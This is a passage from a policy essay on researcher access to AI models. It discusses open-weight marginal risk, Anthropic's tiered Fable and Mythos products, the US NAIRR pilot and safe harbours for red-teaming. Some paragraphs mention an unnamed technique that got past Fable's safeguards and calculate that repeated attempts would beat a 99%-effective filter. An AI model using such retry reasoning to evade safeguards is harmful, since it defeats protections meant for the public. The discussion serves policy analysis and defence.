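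The first premise is therefore true of the very best models but few others. A researcher who can use a model some months old can usually download one, and then needs computing time more than permission. Hosted access is still needed to study the newest models, or the safeguards of a particular American product. It could become more important if the supply of open models shrinks. Some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

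### Whether restriction still helps

Restricting access to a model may achieve nothing if a similarly capable one is free to download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, developed the reasoning behind this objection. It argued that critics of open models should measure marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. An assessment should identify the threat, establish the existing risk and defences, show what the open model adds and how easily people could defend against it, and state its assumptions. The paper found that most existing studies of misuse had not done enough of this to establish the marginal risk.

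In their two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake intimate images of real people. The first judgement looks weaker now that an open-weight model can build working exploits by itself. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre described the attacks it saw in autumn 2026 as faster and cheaper but not new, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

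The 2022 post's standard example of misuse was the mass production of political text. Today a propagandist can do that with an open-weight model on a rented server, so watching for it on a hosted research platform prevents very little. The same objection applies strongly to the post's plan to restrict models that academics train with public money, because few of them will be more capable than models already available for download. The exceptions are likely to be specialised models, for instance in biology, that have no open equivalent.

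Seger and colleagues, including Anderljung, defended restricting a narrower class of models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release has large benefits, but argued that the risks of some future models might outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not release such models openly, "at least not initially". The word "initially" matters because the newest models are, by definition, those without an open equivalent.

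On this view, restriction mainly delays the spread of capabilities. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, argues that the developers with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous ability first, and that others will reach it later as training becomes cheaper. In the meantime, the leading developers can warn others and help build defences. Helen Toner, then at CSET, later called this interval an "adaptation buffer" and argued that governments should plan to use it, since they could not expect to stop the spread altogether.

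The five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model are a fair test of hosted access. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its model to selected defenders, who used it to secure important software before a comparable model was freely available. Five months is enough time to fix many known flaws in major programs, but much less than most hospitals or local governments need to replace old systems. Distillation may shorten the next interval. Filters on dangerous subjects do not prevent distillation, because a distiller can learn a great deal from the answers to harmless coding questions.

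If restricting access to a model helps only for a while, the restrictions should be temporary. A platform could put a new model in its strictest tier and relax the rules once open models match it. Heim and Anderljung's 2022 suggestion for reviewing projects would partly do this, because its compute thresholds would rise as the leading models grew.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic now sells a model under an arrangement much like the one GovAI's *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* proposed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products, released on 9 November, use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

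When Fable's safeguards flag a query in one of Anthropic's apps, the app usually sends it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. By default, Anthropic also keeps prompts and replies from both products for 30 days to monitor them for safety. The arrangement combines vetting, limits on queries and monitoring, the three layers that Anderljung and colleagues recommended.

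The safeguards have little effect on most research. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The safeguards have hindered biologists more. When Anthropic launched the first version in June, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In August the company cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these errors (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), but it continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

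The rerouting also complicates research on Fable. A study of how Fable answers security questions through the app would partly measure Opus 4.8's answers. API customers have to set up the rerouting themselves, which should make it easier to keep the two models' answers apart.

Fable's first weeks also tested the host's power to change the rules. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department restricted both products because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could exploit them. Anthropic responded by disabling them worldwide, then restored access at the start of July with a new filter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the filter blocked the technique that had prompted the restrictions in over 99% of cases. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an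 independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The host therefore also needs to monitor failed attempts and close the accounts responsible.

No developer could have withdrawn, repaired and restored a model in this way after publishing its weights. But withdrawing the model also interrupted the work of every legitimate user for more than two weeks, including researchers in countries that had no part in the decision. Shevlane's critics feared this kind of centralised control, although in this case a government acted first.

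Anthropic's tiers also serve a different purpose from those in the GovAI proposal. Anthropic vets organisations that want to use the model for security and medical work, whereas Anderljung and colleagues wanted a platform for people who study the models. A political scientist studying when Fable's safeguards fail, or which users they wrongly block, would not obviously qualify for either of Anthropic's programmes.

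## Whether a public computing programme can supply the models

A political scientist who does not qualify for Anthropic's programmes could turn to a public one, if it had the models. The fourth premise of the GovAI argument is that a public computing programme can obtain them. The NAIRR's history since 2022 is the obvious test of that premise. It cannot show how much influence GovAI had, because OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months after the GovAI post appeared, and anyone planning a research programme after that was likely to think of offering commercial models anyway.

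### The task force's plan

In its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. GovAI and Anthropic both commented on the interim report, but the final plan does not provide for researchers to study hosted models through an API.

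The plan treats models mainly as files that researchers would share through an "AI data commons" and download for free. For other uses, researchers would spend credits priced according to the cost of computing time and storage. The NAIRR Task Force allowed that credits might also buy "other services", so its rules could have covered API queries, but it hoped academics would train large models themselves. It wanted at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion weights. It calculated that the full system could serve 75,000 users and still let up to 120 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3, which was by then almost three years old.

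The task force adopted open source as the principle for products developed with federal funds, whereas Anderljung and colleagues wanted to keep models trained with public money away from criminals and propagandists. It made exceptions for some small businesses and for protected data, but not for models that could be misused. The plan does include a secure zone, where staff would vet people and projects and check what left the system. Many of these controls would suit a dangerous model, but the task force designed them for sensitive data such as health records.

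The plan comes closer to meeting Heim and Anderljung's request for more review of larger projects. Applicants who wanted more resources would have to meet a higher standard, though mainly to show that their projects deserved them. The task force's draft law would also have required a safety, privacy and civil rights review of applications.

### What companies gave the pilot

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days. It opened in January 2024 with contributions from 25 private partners, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. Unlike the task force's plan, the pilot included companies' hosted models. NSF describes these offers:

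| Company | Contribution | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for its models | Research on safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and courses at historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude | Ten researchers working on climate change |
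| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, with access to models including OpenAI's | Credits cover computing as well as models |
| Groq | Access to its hosted service for running models | Up to ten research teams |
| SambaNova | Hosted language models that researchers can fine-tune | Training and technical support included |

Only OpenAI's first offer was reserved for the kind of research that GovAI had in mind. Its $1 million comes to about $53 for each of the 19,000 AI doctoral students whom Anderljung and colleagues counted, or about half the price of one $100 study of GPT-3. Anthropic's ten places were for people who wanted to use Claude on climate problems, not for people who wanted to study Claude itself. NSF describes both companies' offers in terms of credits and API access and doesn't mention activations or gradients, so the pilot mostly made ordinary access cheaper.

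Researchers could not apply for the companies' contributions until a second call in spring 2024. NSF made open models readily available through the pilot's website but required an application for API access to certain models. GovAI had proposed a similar tiered system to restrict models with a high potential for misuse, but the pilot was rationing scarce credits. The pilot also did not build a single guarded platform. Privacy and security arrangements vary by provider, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

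### Applying for tokens

Michael and Middelkoop (2025) describe how to apply in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. An applicant at an eligible American organisation writes a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A committee then matches successful projects to resources, and applicants get a decision within three months. A newer "start-up" route takes two weeks but offers only a small allocation for up to three months. Full projects must finish within a year and share their results openly. The pilot pays nothing towards salaries or other research costs.

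Every provider has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the organisers to hide their proposals from the companies. Researchers who want to test a company's model do not have this option, because the company supplies it. Michael and Middelkoop do not mention a company veto, but a researcher planning an unflattering study might reasonably hesitate to show the company the proposal.

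The pilot partly met GovAI's second recommendation, to let researchers spend their compute budgets on API queries. Applicants can state their needs in tokens or dollars as well as processor hours. But researchers can spend each company's credits only on that company's service, so they cannot exchange spare processor hours for queries to Claude.

One of the sample applications in the slides requests $16,000 of GPT-4o credits to answer questions from the million people who use a scientific data portal each month. The slides rate it "excellent" and advise applicants to show their maths. The stated monthly cost of $1,335 should be $1,375. OpenAI's whole $1 million would support about 60 projects of this size. The project would also use the model as a tool. So did a University of Michigan team that used OpenAI's models, among other resources, to search for energy-storage materials. NSF publicised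 that work as an early success in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

NSF says the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026. The published totals do not separate projects that used companies' models from those that used only computing time. Anthropic's and Groq's original offers covered at most 20 researchers or teams in total, which suggests that API access was a small part of the pilot.

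The donations have also been unsteady. ALCF, a government supercomputing centre in Illinois, warns on its *NAIRR Program* page that resources may disappear from the pilot once partners have committed what they offered. By September 2025 the organisers listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". The list still included OpenAI and Anthropic, and a University of California, Riverside guide, *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, advertised their API credits as late as February 2026.

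### An operations centre that cannot buy models

The Trump administration kept the NAIRR and explicitly included models in its plans for it. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for partnerships with leading technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the NAIRR pilot. It also recommended a "lean" permanent operation for the programme.

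NSF invited bids in September 2025 in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). A year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, to run the new NAIRR Operations Center. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the award is $35 million over five years. The centre will build a single national website for the NAIRR, support users, and bring together computing, data, models and software from many providers.

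NSF stated that the centre would receive no money to acquire or operate the hardware and other infrastructure that researchers use in their projects, or to run competitions for selecting and funding resources. The centre's award averages $7 million a year. The task force had wanted about $60 million a year for a similar body and another $375 million a year for the resources.

A developer that offers free access can therefore join the NAIRR easily, but one that wants payment will have to get it from a source other than the NAIRR. NSF could still fund access directly, since its definition of a NAIRR resource includes models and allows public funding. Until it or another agency does, the supply of closed models depends on what companies choose to donate.

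### What would persuade a developer

Anderljung and colleagues expected incentives to be the hardest part of their proposal, and the NAIRR has tried only the easy ones. Goodwill, reputation and the prospect of useful criticism may explain why companies gave, and can also explain why their gifts were small and came with conditions. A company gets most of the credit just for taking part and little more for adding another hundred researchers or exposing its model's internals.

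Payment might change this. The task force's main alternative to paying suppliers was barter, in which companies would contribute models or other resources in exchange for NAIRR resources. This could attract a start-up that needs computing time, but it offers little to OpenAI or Google, which have far more computing power than the NAIRR.

The government has more leverage over researchers who use its computers. "Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models" proposes that models trained on the NAIRR be made available on its structured access platform by default. The NAIRR pilot instead requires projects to share their results openly. Open sharing is the better rule for most models, but not for the few specialised ones with no open equivalent.

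The government also directly controls its own systems, which GovAI suggested opening to researchers, by compulsion if necessary. Federal agencies have contributed data sets, computing time, software and advice to the pilot, but the contributions that NSF lists do not include access to any system that an agency uses to make decisions about people, such as one that flags suspected fraud. This is the clearest opportunity that the NAIRR has missed, because it would not have to outbid anyone for these systems or persuade a company to share its secrets.

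### Whether API credits subsidise dominant firms

If public money did pay for access, much of it would go to a few very large companies. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research organisations, objected in a 2021 joint response to the NAIRR task force that a NAIRR built on big technology companies' infrastructure would entrench those companies' power while claiming to democratise AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, raised similar concerns about public computing schemes in *Computing Commons* (2025).

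In the pilot, companies donated the model access, so they were subsidising the researchers. That does not fully answer the objection, because free credits can create paying customers. The data portal in the sample application would depend on OpenAI to answer its users, and after 12 months its operators would have to pay for access, apply again or rebuild the service around another model.

The best reply is that researchers have to use a company's model to scrutinise it. Similarly, a consumer group that tests cars has to buy them from carmakers, and nobody regards this as industrial policy. The sums need not be large. The five cheap studies per doctoral student that Anderljung and colleagues imagined would cost $9.5 million, less than 0.5% of the task force's budget for resources. One $6,000 study of an AI agent per student would cost $114 million, or about 5%.

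This reply works only when the company's model is the subject of the research. A scientist who just needs a good language model can often use an open one, which a public programme can host without paying the developer. A sensible rule would fund closed APIs only for researchers who are studying those models or can show that no open model will do. The pilot has no such rule, and the $16,000 application would probably not qualify under one.

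### When companies choose their own critics

Researchers can also apply directly to developers for access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits per project, and Anthropic has offered free credits for work on safety and alignment. These schemes are quicker to set up than a national resource, and the staff who run them know the models. But $1,000 would cover only a sixth of a $6,000 agent study, and the companies decide who receives credits.

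*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that company-run access programmes cannot replace independent access, because they reach too few people, provide too little money and are not independent of the company's interests. A company may favour friendly researchers without openly rejecting critics. Researchers who use ordinary accounts instead could lose them or even be sued, because the methods they need, such as trying to get round a model's safeguards, often break the terms of service.

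Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would be a promise not to sue over safety research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers doing such work from losing their accounts. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, so that companies would not be choosing their own critics. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and a shared way to send them to every affected developer, since a flaw in one model often appears in others.

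A safe harbour would suit the NAIRR now because it needs no purchasing budget. The Operations Center could ask each contributing company to accept its reviewers' judgement about who is a genuine researcher, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. This protection would matter more now that companies watch for distillation, because a large evaluation can resemble it. A safe harbour would not give researchers access to a model's internals or pay for their queries.

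### Open models on public machines

Public programmes have had more success with open-weight models, which they can host without asking the developer's permission. The National Research Platform (NRP), a computing network supported by NSF and led by the University of California San Diego, hosts such models and lets researchers query them through an API. NRP recommends Qwen for demanding reasoning and Kimi, GLM or MiniMax for coding agents, all four of which come from Chinese companies. It suggests OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, for research that others need to reproduce, and gives it long-term support, which reduces the risk that the model will change or disappear during a study.

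According to a guide from UW-Madison Data Science, NRP has no published cap on the number of tokens a researcher can use, though it limits how many requests can run at once. NRP is led by the University of California San Diego, which is also home to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, the organisation that now runs the NAIRR's operations. The NAIRR could therefore offer much of GovAI's first recommendation for open models by extending existing services, with NRP handling ordinary queries and the National Deep Inference Fabric supporting work on model internals.

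NSF is also paying for new open models. In August 2025 it and Nvidia announced $152 million for a project led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) to build models for scientific research. NSF's share is $75 million, more than twice its award to the Operations Center. Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, so researchers can trace a model's behaviour back to what it learned from, which they can't do through company APIs like those the pilot offered.

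For research on how language models work in general, this may be a better use of public money than API credits. It cannot replace access to the leading commercial models, because researchers cannot learn how often Fable's safeguards fail by studying an Ai2 model.

Britain has handled computing and model access separately. Its AI Research Resource awards researchers time on supercomputers, chiefly Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, where they can run open models. It does not provide the API access to private labs' models that Heim, Anderljung and their three co-authors requested in 2023. The government has negotiated model access directly with developers. Its AI Security Institute tests some companies' models before release, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to give British scientists priority access to several of its scientific models. These arrangements serve government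 evaluators and scientists who want tools. An academic who wants to scrutinise a closed model still has to ask the company.
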